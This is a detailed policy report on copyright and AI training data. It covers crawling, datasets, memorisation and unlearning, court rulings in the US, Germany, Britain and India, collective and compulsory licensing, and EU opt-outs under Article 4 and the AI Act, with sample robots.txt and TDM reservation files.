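# Consent and payment for AI training data: opt-outs, collective licences and compulsory licences

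## How AI training uses creators' works and what control over it requires

Generative AI models, the systems behind chatbots and image generators, learn from large collections of text, pictures, music and video, much of it under copyright. Developers have asked permission from few of the people who made this material and have paid even fewer. Lawmakers, courts, publishers and artists' groups are now arguing over how much say those people should have, and most proposals take one of three forms. An opt-out lets a developer train on a work unless its owner has objected. A collective licence lets one organisation give permission and collect fees on behalf of many owners. A compulsory licence lets a developer use any work for a set fee, and the owner cannot refuse.

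What opt-outs, collective licences and compulsory licences can achieve depends on which stage of a model's development they apply to and who can use them.

### From a web page to a model

In a hypothetical example, a freelance journalist writes a feature for a regional newspaper, which publishes it on its website with a drawing by a freelance illustrator. The steps that follow are ordinary practice. In May 2025 the U.S. Copyright Office examined each of those steps in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* and found copying at almost all of them.

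A newspaper's server sends its pages to any program that requests them, including readers' browsers and crawlers. Crawlers are programs that move through the web and save the pages they find. The newspaper can use robots.txt, a text file on its site, to list the pages that crawlers should not visit, but the file can't stop a crawler whose operator ignores it.

AI developers get a good deal of their web text from Common Crawl, a nonprofit foundation that has been copying the web into a free public archive since 2007. The archive holds more than 250 billion pages. Scraped web text, including Common Crawl's, made up 82 per cent of the training mix for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. When the foundation's crawler, CCBot, fetches the journalist's article, it makes the first copy that the newspaper does not control. A refusal has its full effect at this point, because if CCBot skips a page,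 nobody can later take that page from the archive. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Skrenta (2025), the foundation's executive director, wrote that CCBot identifies itself, honours robots.txt and does not go behind paywalls. Publishers dispute the claim about paywalls.

A refusal has much less effect once the page is in the archive. Common Crawl stores pages in WARC files, and Skrenta says the foundation cannot edit those files after publication without breaking them. When a publisher asks for removal, the foundation leaves the publisher's addresses out of later crawls and hides the old pages from its public search tools, but the old files remain. The New York Times asked for removal in July 2023, and that November its spokesman said the paper was pleased that Common Crawl had complied. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* reports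 that the journalist Alex Reisner, working for The Atlantic, later found many Times articles still in the archive.

The dispute has since grown. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the trade body Digital Content Next sent the foundation a cease-and-desist letter, demanding that it stop collecting members' protected content and remove what it already holds. Common Crawl publishes a registry of site owners who have opted out, and a single entry from the News/Media Alliance, another American trade body, covers more than 900 news sites. The Alliance's head, Danielle Coffey, complained in remarks printed by MediaPost that the foundation was "failing to honor our opt outs to remove content already taken". Skrenta replies that nobody at the foundation ever called removal instantaneous or complete. The two sides largely agree that the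 opt-out works for future collection rather than for content already taken.

Few developers train on the raw archive. They either filter out error pages, duplicates, explicit material and poor prose themselves or download a version that somebody else has filtered. Software then strips "read more" buttons and like counts from each document, and sometimes the author's name and copyright notice too. Meta employees testified in a lawsuit that the company removed such information from its training data along with other repetitive text. Finally, the compilers merge collections. The Pile, a text dataset used to train several language models, combines 22 subsets and repeats documents from the ones its compilers valued most. Each download, format change and filtered subset creates another copy.

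A refusal can still work at this stage if whoever builds the dataset checks for it. Removing one more article takes almost no extra work in a process that already discards millions of documents. Matching the refusal to the article is harder, because the article may have lost its byline during cleaning or come from another site that reposted it. Books3, one part of the Pile, consisted of 196,640 books from an unauthorised file-sharing source, so a robots.txt file on the author's or publisher's own site could not have kept them out.

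The illustrator's drawing may instead be listed in a dataset such as LAION-5B, an open dataset for training image generators that contains captions and web addresses but no image files. Its developers downloaded the images to examine them and then discarded them, so each user of the dataset has to download them again. If the newspaper takes the drawing down, later users won't get it, but earlier users will keep their copies. A watermark gives her little protection. LAION's developers treated watermarks as a flaw in the data and flagged any image with more than an 80 per cent chance of having one.

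For training, the developer copies the dataset again, onto fast storage, and feeds it to the model in batches. Software has already cut the article into tokens, numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. The model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. At each point in the article, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program compares those probabilities with the token that comes next in the journalist's text, and adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more probable in that context. It does this for every token in the article, then moves on to the next document. Each batch stays in memory only temporarily, and whether it stays long enough to count legally as a copy depends on the hardware and software.

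It is harder to tell whether the finished weights contain the article. The advocacy group Public Knowledge pointed out that the image generator Stable Diffusion takes up about 4 gigabytes and was trained on some 80,000 gigabytes of pictures, so it cannot hold them all, but it can hold some. When researchers typed in the name Ann Graham Lotz, they got back a near-identical copy of a portrait from the training data. Another group found that a mid-sized language model had memorised at least one per cent of the Pile, a dataset of more than 200 million documents. Models are more likely to memorise duplicated or unusual examples, which suggests that an article reposted on fifty sites is more likely to survive in the weights than one that appeared once. The Copyright Office concluded that weights count as a copy of a work when the model has retained a substantial part of its protected expression.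 Courts in Munich and London have reached opposite conclusions about different models, as Mogens Jensen, a Danish member of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, recounts in the Assembly's *Copyright enforcement in the artificial intelligence environment* (2026).

Then the developer releases the model. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their main models on servers they control and sell access to the models. Meta and others have published their weights, and nobody can recall the copies that people have downloaded. In one month of 2025, users downloaded a version of Meta's Llama 3 more than six million times, and other companies have trained Llama models further to build their own products.

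### Refusing after training

If the journalist learns of this and objects only once the model is on sale, the developer can delete the article from its dataset and train the next model without it. Deleting the article does not change the existing model. No group of weights is tied to the article alone, because every document in the dataset influenced the same weights.

Researchers call the attempt to undo that push machine unlearning. *Position* (2026), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, argues for a strict definition, under which a model is judged by how closely it resembles one retrained on the same data without the part to be forgotten. Retraining meets this definition automatically, but it repeats the stage that often takes orders of magnitude more data and computing power than any other, which is disproportionate for removing one article.

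Methods that need less computation only approximate the result. One of them, gradient ascent, reverses the training step on the unwanted text, so that the model becomes less likely to produce it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of such methods, distinguishes those that try to remove knowledge from those that only steer the model's behaviour and leave traces of the knowledge inside it. Tests can also overstate how much a model has forgotten. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026), a study of EU copyright, cites work in which a model passed a test of whether it had forgotten a text but could still reproduce material derived from it, such as fan fiction. Paraphrased questions can also make a model reproduce text it seemed to have forgotten.

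An objector can more realistically get a filter on the model's output. Anthropic and the music publisher Concord agreed to a court order under which Anthropic maintains safeguards against infringing responses. Users sometimes get around such safeguards, and a filter does not undo the training.

Major developers often keep their training datasets for future projects too, and every group that downloaded an old release of Common Crawl still has the pages that a publisher has since asked the Common Crawl Foundation to remove. To get their work removed from every copy, the journalist would have to find and persuade each holder separately.

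A developer can still pay for a work years after training on it, and in January 2026 the European Parliament's legal affairs committee asked the European Commission to examine payment for past use. Once a model has been trained on a work, the right to refuse that model's use of it becomes in practice a claim for compensation, unless a court is prepared to order the developer to withdraw the model.

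### Fetching a page to answer a question

An AI assistant may also open the article to answer a user's question about its subject. The Copyright Office describes how Anthropic's Claude can answer a question about the 2024 Emmy awards. Claude writes a few search queries, sends them to the search engine Brave Search, receives the full text of the top results and uses that text to write its answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The program that opens the page for the user is a user-triggered fetcher, which differs from a training crawler that gathers pages for a future model.

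Fetching also makes copies, and some chat systems keep the retrieved text in the conversation history. But fetching does not change the model's weights, so a refusal can take effect at the next request. Some operators copy pages into their own database beforehand, and a refusal then takes effect only when they update it. A newspaper may sensibly want fetching but not training, since an assistant that cites an article could send readers to it.

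The New York Times and a group of regional papers have accused Brave of scraping news from the web and selling it to the leading AI companies as training data, according to Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content*. If the accusation is true, a page that a publisher opened to a search engine can still end up in a model's training data.

### Creators, rightsholders and collecting societies

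The journalist in the example signed a contract that gives the newspaper the copyright in his article, including the right to license it, so he is the creator but the newspaper is the rightsholder. If the newspaper sells an AI developer access to its archive, he cannot stop the sale, and his contract determines whether he gets any of the fee. If the newspaper turns the developer down, he cannot license the article himself. The illustrator kept her copyright and allowed the newspaper only to publish her drawing beside the article, so she is both creator and rightsholder. But the newspaper writes the robots.txt file, so she still depends on the newspaper to pass on her refusal.

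Gervais and Finlay (2026) point out in *Collective Management* that copyright divides into separate rights, that different people can hold them in different countries, and that one licence may need the consent of authors, publishers, producers and heirs. These people don't all want the same thing. AI developers already license material from traditional publishers, but European bodies representing writers, journalists and literary translators said in a joint statement that most of their members remained strictly opposed to the use of their work for generative AI. A publisher can therefore agree to a deal that overrides the wishes of the people whose work it covers.

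When there are many owners and many users, negotiating over each work separately is too expensive for both sides. A collecting society instead pools its members' rights, sells licences to the whole repertoire, monitors use and shares out the income under its own rules. The first ones arose in the nineteenth century, mainly in music, and the standard example is still the radio station that plays hundreds of songs a day and could not negotiate with every songwriter.

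Gervais and Finlay, who want more collective licensing for AI and whose paper appears on a licensing body's website, distinguish several forms. A voluntary collective licence covers only the works of owners who have joined. Under an extended collective licence, once a substantial number of owners in a category have signed up, the law extends the licence to the rest, who can usually withdraw. Some countries impose a compulsory licence, which no owner can refuse. Under a levy, manufacturers of blank discs or phone storage pay a charge when they make or sell the product, to compensate for the music their customers will copy, and the money goes to composers, publishers and record labels.

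### Agreement or a set price

A distinction from legal theory sorts these schemes. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, argued that the law settles two separate matters whenever interests collide. It settles who has the entitlement, and it settles how to protect it. A property rule protects an entitlement if anyone who wants it must buy it from the holder at a price that both accept. The holder has a veto. A liability rule protects it if anyone may take it on paying a value that some organ of the state has fixed, and then the holder's complaint that he would have asked for more gets him nowhere. One and the same thing can fall under both. When a neighbour wants to buy a man's house, a property rule applies, and when the government takes the house for a road, a liability rule does. (Their third category, inalienability, covers things that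 the law forbids people to sell at all.)

The usual argument for a liability rule is that bargaining costs too much. *Rethinking Legal Rights* (1986) states the argument in terms of efficiency: where negotiation is expensive, letting the person who values the entitlement most take it and pay damages reproduces the result that a working market would have reached. Training on billions of works looks like a clear example. Collecting societies are an alternative, since they reduce the cost of bargaining and can let rights holders keep their veto.

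| Scheme | If the rightsholder does nothing | If the rightsholder refuses | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-out | Use goes ahead without payment | Use needs agreement | Property rule, but only for those who object |
| Voluntary collective licence | Use needs agreement | Use needs agreement | Property rule; members let the society bargain for them |
| Extended collective licence | Use goes ahead for the society's fee | Use needs agreement | Property rule for those who withdraw, something near a liability rule for the rest |
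| Compulsory licence | Use goes ahead for a set fee | Refusal has no effect | Liability rule |
| Levy | Use goes ahead; money goes into a common fund | Refusal has no effect | Liability rule, with no price for the particular work |

The opt-out fits the scheme least well. Developers may train on a work until the rightsholder objects, so a rightsholder who stays silent can neither block the training nor claim payment. The default, and how easy it is to change, therefore matter more than what the right is called. An extended licence also fits awkwardly, because the society and the developer negotiate the fee and no public body has to set it. The difference matters little to an illustrator who has never heard of the society, since others set the fee either way.

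### Five conditions of control

The table shows how each scheme formally affects rightsholders, but control for the person who made the work requires more. According to Council of Europe guidelines that Jensen cites, many creators want fair payment, a say over where AI firms use their work, and openness about the data. This report judges each scheme by five conditions, based on those demands and on the weak points in the route from page to model. The conditions are not neutral, because someone who thinks that training needs no permission will reject at least the one about refusal.

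1. Creators can find out that a developer used their work. At present they mostly cannot. Even Common Crawl's public index is a poor guide, since Skrenta himself says that a result of "no captures" does not tell a publisher what the archive stores. Publishers have attacked the EU's template for summaries of training data as too coarse to check. French senators proposed in December 2025 to shift the burden, so that a court would presume use wherever the evidence makes it likely and the developer would have to disprove it.

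2. They can refuse, and in time. For a given model the decision has to reach the developer before training, which means that a right to refuse is worth little to somebody who learns of the use afterwards. Compulsory licences and levies fail this condition by design, and whether payment can make up for that is one of the main disputes.

3. Developers and dataset builders obey the refusal. An entry in a registry is evidence that somebody objected. It takes a measurement of crawlers, or an audit of a dataset, to know whether anything happened as a result.

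4. Money reaches the person who made the work. A fee that stops at the newspaper meets the rightsholder's claim and leaves the journalist where he was. The condition also covers what a society deducts in costs, and how it divides a sum when nobody can tell how much each work contributed to the model.

5. Whoever decides for creators answers to them. Gervais and Finlay ask collecting societies to explain how they collect and distribute royalties, to keep their costs down and to treat all rightsholders equitably. Those are minimum standards of good management. A creator would also need some means of changing the decision, such as a vote on whether to license AI training at all or a way of leaving without losing other income. The same goes for a publisher that licenses its contributors' work, and for a public body that sets a compulsory fee.

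## The case that training needs no permission

Creators can refuse only the uses that the law reserves to them, and many people think the law does not or should not reserve training. AI companies argue this in court, as do some copyright scholars. *A couple of Third Circuit amicus briefs* (Tushnet, 2025) describes a brief in which five American law professors argued to an appeals court that training is fair use. The careful version of the claim covers only works that the developer obtained lawfully, for example by visiting open web pages or buying books.

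Most of the dispute concerns two legal doctrines, fair use and fair dealing. Fair use, in American law, permits some copying without consent. Courts decide whether a use qualifies by weighing four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. Lawyers call a use with a new purpose transformative, and the first factor tends to favour it. Fair dealing, in India, Canada and Britain, permits copying only for purposes listed in a statute, and only if the dealing is also fair. Kupferschmid (2026), in *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone*, counts more than 100 lawsuits against AI companies, most of which depend on fair use. Six judgments from four countries matter most so far.

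| Case | Court and date | Works and system | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartz v. Anthropic | US district court, San Francisco, June 2025 | Books; Claude | Training fair; keeping pirated copies not fair |
| Kadrey v. Meta | Same court, June 2025 | Books; Llama | Fair use, for want of evidence of market harm |
| GEMA v. OpenAI | Munich Regional Court, November 2025 | Song lyrics; ChatGPT | Lyrics in the model and in its answers infringe |
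| Getty Images v. Stability AI | High Court, London, November 2025 | Photographs; Stable Diffusion | Model is not an infringing copy; no ruling on training |
| ANI v. OpenAI | Delhi High Court, July 2026 | News articles; ChatGPT | Fair dealing, provisionally |
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross | US appeals court, Philadelphia, September 2026 | Legal summaries; a search engine | Not fair use |

### Patterns and copies

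Copyright protects the particular words or picture an author made, but leaves facts, ideas, styles and the regularities of a language free for everyone to use. Defenders of training without permission say that a model takes only these free elements. Training on the journalist's article shifts the model's weights only slightly. The developer copies the article several times in the process, but no reader sees those copies, so they cannot replace the article. On this view, copying that never puts the work before a reader does none of the harm that copyright exists to prevent.

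American precedent supports that last step. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, cites three cases in which courts allowed what lawyers call intermediate copying. In iParadigms, a company stored students' essays to detect plagiarism, and in HathiTrust and Google Books, the defendants scanned whole libraries to make them searchable.

In Bartz, Judge William Alsup accepted almost all of the argument. Anthropic had bought and scanned millions of printed books and downloaded more than seven million from pirate sites. Alsup held that training on the books was fair use, because the purpose was to generate new text and the authors did not allege that Claude had given users copies of their work. He held that scanning the purchased books was also fair use. The authors complained that the model would produce competing books, which Alsup compared to complaining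 about teaching schoolchildren to write. He did not accept that fair use covered keeping the pirated copies in a permanent library, and Anthropic later settled that claim for $1.5 billion.

Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria, in the same court, decided Kadrey for Meta. He rejected the comparison with schoolchildren because teaching them to write does not enable one person to produce thousands of competing works in a fraction of the usual time. Chhabria agreed that training was highly transformative, but thought that in many cases large numbers of machine-made books would reduce sales of human ones so much that the use would be unfair, even if the output copied nobody. Lawyers call this effect market dilution. Meta won because the thirteen authors had barely argued the point and had no evidence for it. Chhabria was also more lenient than Alsup on piracy. Meta had downloaded books from pirate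 libraries, and he treated the downloads as a step towards a transformative use, but left open a claim that Meta had passed files on to others as it downloaded them.

The Third Circuit, the appeals court in Philadelphia, then addressed the premise that copies nobody sees are harmless. Ross Intelligence had built a search engine that answered plain-language legal questions with passages from judges' opinions. To train it, Ross hired a contractor, which wrote about 25,000 memos, each pairing a question with four to six passages graded from great to irrelevant. For the questions, the writers drew on thousands of headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors at Thomson Reuters write for its research service, Westlaw. Ross's users never saw the headnotes. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called the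 dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and ruled against Ross over 2,243 headnotes.

*Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the appeals judges accepted that using headnotes in training was arguably a little different from showing them to lawyers, but then considered the purpose of the training. Ross, like Thomson Reuters, used headnotes to help people find relevant law, which made its use "minimally transformative, at best". Ross also hoped to replace Westlaw, whereas Google Books could send readers to the books. Ross had taken less than a tenth of one per cent of the headnotes, but this did not help its case, because its contractor could have written the questions from some ten million uncopyrighted opinions. Using headnotes was merely quicker, and the court wrote, "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying." The court therefore counted the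 amount taken against Ross. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit noted that the trial judge had counted it in Ross's favour because none of the headnotes reached the public.

Commentators disagree about how far the ruling reaches. Before the hearing, Jahner's *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (2026) listed three differences from the big chatbot cases: Ross's system wrote nothing of its own, its raw material was low in creativity, and it competed directly with Westlaw. Madigan, writing for a rightsholders' body in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026), thinks the reasoning carries over to those cases. Authors Alliance, a group of authors who favour fair use, calls the ruling a disservice to the doctrine in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026). The safest reading is that using a work for training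 does not by itself make the copying fair. A court will look at what the finished product does, and for a chatbot that means asking Chhabria's question of whether it competes with the works it was trained on.

### Fair dealing in Delhi

The Delhi High Court has given the broadest judicial support for unlicensed training. ANI, an Indian news agency, had asked the court to order OpenAI to stop using its articles, and Justice Amit Bansal refused on 24 July 2026.

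Bansal first found for ANI that storing a literary work electronically is reproduction under Indian law, even for a moment, and that deleting the file later does not undo it. OpenAI therefore needed an exception, and it relied on the one for "private or personal use, including research". According to Intepat's *ANI vs OpenAI Judgment*, Bansal held that a company can use works privately if it keeps them in a closed space where no human can read or download them, that research no longer means only research by humans, and that a commercial motive does not disqualify it, since Parliament had expressly excluded commercial use in other clauses. SpicyIP's *ANI v. OpenAI* (2026) welcomes the court's description of fair dealing as a right of users that judges should read generously. Geist (2026), in *From CCH to ChatGPT*, traces that idea to a 2004 Canadian Supreme Court ruling about a law library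 that made photocopies for lawyers.

The dealing also had to be fair. Bansal drew his test from the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, which allows exceptions only in special cases that do not conflict with a work's normal exploitation or unreasonably harm its owner. He asked whether OpenAI had used the articles only for training, whether ANI had suffered commercially and whether the public benefited, and found for OpenAI on all three questions. ANI had shown no lost subscribers or revenue.

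The ruling settles only whether to grant an interim order, and Bansal wrote that his findings would not bind the trial. ANI's examples were all newer than the models' training data, so it had not shown that OpenAI trained on those articles. Bansal considered the exception only because OpenAI admitted storing some of ANI's work, and he did not decide whether it covers pirated or paywalled copies. ANI has appealed, arguing that the Indian statute provides for fair dealing but not fair use (Business Standard, *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling*, 2026). As in Kadrey, the developer won partly because the other side brought no figures on market harm, and a claimant who measures its losses might do better in either court.

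### Clearing rights in billions of works

A second argument would hold even if training did copy something of value. A language model needs an enormous amount of text, and nearly every piece has an owner whom somebody would have to find and bargain with. The Pile, described earlier, has over 200 million documents. If clearing each one took five dollars' worth of staff time, a hypothetical and rather low figure, a developer would spend over a billion dollars before paying any owner. Most single documents are worth far less than five dollars to a developer, so a rule requiring consent would leave most of them unused and their owners would earn nothing.

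Economists call this waste the tragedy of the anticommons, in which a resource goes unused because too many people can each block its use. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a September 2026 policy brief from the Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank, applies the idea to AI training. Meta paid for the brief, which estimates that mining without any restriction would add €1.2 trillion to the EU's output by 2035. The present EU rule, under which developers may mine a work unless its owner has opted out, would keep €942 billion of that, or 79 per cent. The brief describes the other €258 billion as the cost of letting creators object and recommends accepting it. It defends the opt-out as a middle course and warns that mandatory licences would drive developers abroad.

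There are reasons besides Meta's money to treat those figures with care. The two parts add up to the whole €1.2 trillion, so Biga measures every gain relative to the licensing regime. The size of the gain therefore depends on the premise that requiring licences would substantially slow the development of AI, which the other side denies. The figures also measure total output, so they don't show whether a particular translator would gain.

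Courts have disagreed about whether a licensing requirement would stop AI development. Bansal found that building language models would become economically unviable if training required licences from multiple sources, according to Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*. Chhabria called it ridiculous to think that rulings against developers would stop the technology. He reasoned that if the works are as necessary as the companies say, the companies will find a way to pay for them. There is some evidence that small models can do without unlicensed text. In 2025 researchers led by the nonprofit EleutherAI trained two models only on public-domain and openly licensed writing, and these roughly matched Meta's early Llama models of the same size. It is unclear whether the method would work for the largest models, which need far more text.

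Even if every figure were right, high bargaining costs would be a reason to remove the owner's veto but not the payment. A liability rule of the kind Calabresi and Melamed described would let developers use the work without bargaining and still require them to pay for it. Anyone who wants training to be free as well as unlicensed has to argue instead that it takes nothing the owner was entitled to sell.

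### Small developers and large fees

Defenders of free training argue that even if licensing were feasible, many developers could not afford it. A licence for a large archive costs about the same however many customers the buyer has, so a big company can spread the fee across its customers, while a university group or a startup cannot. Developers who give their model weights away have no sales from which to recover the fee. Publishers would also rather negotiate with a few rich buyers than with hundreds of poor ones. A licensing market might therefore leave AI development to the companies whose power worries creators most.

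When the owner of the data is also a rival, a right to refuse can become a way to keep newcomers out, and a fee schedule doesn't help if the owner won't sell. Ross is the best example. Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted* reports Thomson Reuters' own argument that Ross went through the contractor after Thomson Reuters had refused it a licence. Meanwhile, Thomson Reuters was training its own AI search function on the same headnotes. Ross closed its platform in 2021, five years before the appeals court ruled, and blamed the cost of the lawsuit.

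But copyright has always allowed owners to turn rivals away, and the court found that Ross could have used another source. The general claim about concentration also has few measurements behind it. Biga identifies a risk that the frictions of opt-outs will permanently lock some actors out, which suggests that the problem is not limited to licences. Free text would not make smaller developers equal to the largest ones, who also have more computing power. SpicyIP welcomes the Delhi ruling but worries that free training will lead to an oligopoly, and suggests that the law might require developers to offer free versions or open weights in return. A fee tied to revenue would address the concern about concentration more directly, because a developer with no revenue would owe nothing.

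### Protection at the output

Biga also points out that copyright still applies to a model's output even if training needs no permission, which creators' groups often overlook. If a chatbot reproduces a poem, the poet can sue. Enforcing rights at that stage costs less because it concerns only the works that are reproduced, and it targets the harm creators fear most, a free substitute for what they sell.

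GEMA v. OpenAI shows that the protection can work. GEMA, the German collecting society for composers and lyricists, sued over nine well-known songs whose lyrics ChatGPT had reproduced almost exactly in reply to simple requests. The Munich court held OpenAI, rather than its users, responsible for those answers. It also held that the model's weights contained copies of the lyrics, because matches of that length could not be chance and a copy still counts when it is spread across many numbers. The judges accepted that the EU exception for text and data mining, the subject of the LAION and Like Company cases, can cover copying works into a dataset, but held that it does not cover lyrics that anyone can get back out of the model.

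In London, the picture agency Getty Images dropped its claim about training during the trial because it could not show that Stability AI had trained Stable Diffusion in Britain. It then argued that the model itself was an infringing copy that Stability had brought into the country. Judge Joanna Smith rejected this argument because the model's weights do not store the photographs and never did. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal. The London court and the court that ruled on song lyrics disagree less about the law than about what the models in their cases stored. Famous lyrics appear on many websites, and a model is more likely to memorise text that is repeated in its training data.

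GEMA is an awkward success for defenders of free training. If memorised text makes the weights a copy, the developer infringes during training, before any user enters a prompt, so the distinction between free input and protected output no longer holds.

The protection also helps some creators far more than others. ANI used prompts designed to make ChatGPT reproduce its articles and still got nothing that the court considered a substantial reproduction. Bansal compared whole works rather than fragments and set aside the facts, which nobody owns. Geist, who supports fair dealing, observes that courts around the world have mostly dismissed claims about outputs because reproduction is hard to prove. A songwriter with a hit may be able to prove it, but a freelance journalist whose article ran on one newspaper's site probably cannot. The protection doesn't cover market dilution, because large numbers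 of new articles can compete with existing ones without copying anyone's words.

### The default and the price

Whichever side is right about harm, what creators can charge depends largely on whether the law requires permission for training. Suppose a developer could replace an archive with other text for $2 million. If training needs permission, the developer will pay up to $2 million for the archive. If training is free, it will pay nothing for the right. If the courts have not decided, and the developer sees one chance in four of losing a lawsuit that would cost it $4 million, it will pay up to $1 million to avoid that risk. Many licences signed while the law is unsettled are partly insurance of this kind. Developers may also pay for things that free use does not supply, such as pages behind a paywall, clean files or a daily feed.

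One article among billions costs almost nothing to replace, so a journalist bargaining alone would get almost nothing even under a strict permission rule. The default matters most to owners of large or irreplaceable collections and to creators who can bargain together.

ANI offered OpenAI a licence for $7.5 million in October 2024 and sued the company the following month. Bansal cited the offer as proof that money could compensate for any loss, which counted against an injunction. He also noted that ANI had never blocked OpenAI's crawlers. As long as his ruling stands, OpenAI has no reason to pay for the right to train.

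American courts assessing market harm have to decide whether to count lost training fees. This is circular, because the owner is entitled to those fees only if training needs permission, which is the question before the court. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count the fees for this reason. The Third Circuit was more receptive. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, quotes its finding that "the market for licensing headnotes as text to train AI is rapidly developing", although the title overstates a ruling that rested heavily on direct competition. If other courts follow, each signed licence becomes evidence for the next plaintiff. Rightsholders would then have a reason to sign even cheap deals, and developers would have a reason to describe their payments as fees for access.

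A developer may also be able to choose which country's default applies by choosing where to train. Getty's claim about training failed because Stability had trained elsewhere. Bansal was stricter with OpenAI, treating storage on American servers as the last step in a process that began with fetching articles from India, and holding provisionally that Indian courts could hear the case. OpenAI is contesting that part of the ruling. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Asks Delhi HC To Rule Copyright Law Cannot Cover Overseas AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the court in a 21 November filing to hold that Indian copyright law does not reach training abroad. If OpenAI wins the point, a developer could train in another country to avoid the requirement even if India required permission for every article.

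## The case for opt-outs under EU law

EU law is a compromise between letting developers train on any work for free and requiring them to ask first. Developers can train on a work for free until the rightsholder objects, and after that they need a licence.

The first argument for that default is that it keeps works nobody would ever license available for training. Suppose the owners of two per cent of the Pile's 200 million documents objected. Software could skip those four million documents at almost no cost, and the developer would negotiate only with the few owners whose archives it badly wanted. The other 196 million, among them old forum posts, product manuals and abandoned blogs, would stay in the dataset without anyone having to search for their owners.

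Under EU law, objecting changes the legal position of an owner who does care. In the US, a publisher that blocks a crawler in its robots.txt file is only making a request, and if a court finds the training to be fair use, the developer owes nothing for the copying. In the EU, the same block withdraws the developer's permission to copy, and the publisher can enforce it without proving lost sales. The publisher can set up the block in a few minutes and then offer to lift it for a fee.

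Some scholars also fear what would replace the opt-out. In its *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, the European Copyright Society warned that a rash ruling could push Europe towards a licence-based economy in which foreign multinationals sell AI as a service, while creators' consent and share of the revenue remain unsettled.

### Article 4 of the copyright directive

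Copying works to train AI is generally illegal in the EU unless an exception applies (Verfassungsblog, 2025). The most important exception is Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive, which covers text and data mining. The directive defines this as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data "in order to generate information", including patterns, trends and correlations. Anyone, including companies, may use the exception for works they have lawful access to, and may keep the copies for as long as the mining requires.

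Under the opt-out in Article 4(3), the exception does not apply to a work if the rightsholder has expressly reserved its use "in an appropriate manner". For content on the open web, the directive gives machine-readable means as an example. The preamble makes this less clear by counting a website's terms and conditions among machine-readable means, although they are written for people to read. Much of the litigation is about what "machine-readable means" covers.

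Article 3 is a separate exception for research organisations and for libraries, museums and other heritage institutions that mine works for scientific research. Rightsholders cannot opt out of it or override it by contract.

Lawyers have argued over whether training a generative model is mining. The AI Act of 2024 suggests that EU lawmakers thought it was, since it requires model providers to obey reservations made under Article 4(3). The Munich court in GEMA v. OpenAI took a narrower view. It accepted that the exception covers building a dataset. But according to headnotes in Bayern.Recht (2025), Bavaria's database of laws and judgments, it found that the exception does not cover the copies made during training, because these do more than prepare for mining. An appeal is pending. If the Munich view prevailed, developers would need a licence for the training step from every owner, including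 those who never objected.

### Duties under the AI Act

Article 4 leaves it to the copyright owner to discover a breach and sue. Since 2 August 2025, the AI Act has also imposed duties on companies that supply general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Under Article 53(1)(c), a provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and must use up-to-date technology to identify and obey reservations. Under Article 53(1)(d), it must publish a summary of the content it trained on, following a template from the Commission's AI Office.

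Under the template, large providers are asked to list only the top tenth of scraped web domains by volume of material. A regional newspaper might appear on the list, but an illustrator's portfolio site almost certainly won't, so she can't tell from the list whether the provider used her drawings.

The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 to help providers meet these duties. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it, and Meta refused. *Stakeholder's consultation and call for expression of interest* (2026), the think tank Open Future's reply to a Commission survey, reproduces Measure 1.3, the Code's rule on opt-outs. Signatories promise to run crawlers that obey robots.txt as standardised by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. They also promise to obey other machine-readable protocols, but only those that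 a standards organisation has adopted or that are widely used and generally agreed on in an EU-level process.

Signatories must publish the names of their crawlers, explain how the crawlers treat robots.txt, and offer automatic notice of changes, for example through a web feed. The promises in Measure 1.3 cover crawlers that a signatory runs or has others run on its behalf, so they don't apply when a developer downloads Common Crawl's ready-made archive. Copyright law still applies to that developer, but the copyright owner has to rely on discovering a breach and suing.

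### What a crawler reads

A crawler asks a website for its robots.txt file before it asks for any page. A newspaper that wants to keep its articles out of two well-known collections might publish this:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Allow: /
```

GPTBot is OpenAI's training crawler and CCBot is Common Crawl's. The slash stands for the whole site, and the asterisk for every crawler not named in the file. A company that launches a crawler under a new name therefore has the newspaper's permission until someone edits the file. In 2024 an Amsterdam court rejected Dutch news publishers' claim against an aggregator, partly because their files named certain AI crawlers but not the aggregator's. The newspaper could instead block every crawler except those of named search engines, but it might then shut out services it would have welcomed.

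The TDM Reservation Protocol was written with Article 4 in mind. A site publishes a small file at a fixed address, and can also put the same statement in the header that accompanies each page:

```
[{"location": "/photos/", "tdm-reservation": 1}]
```

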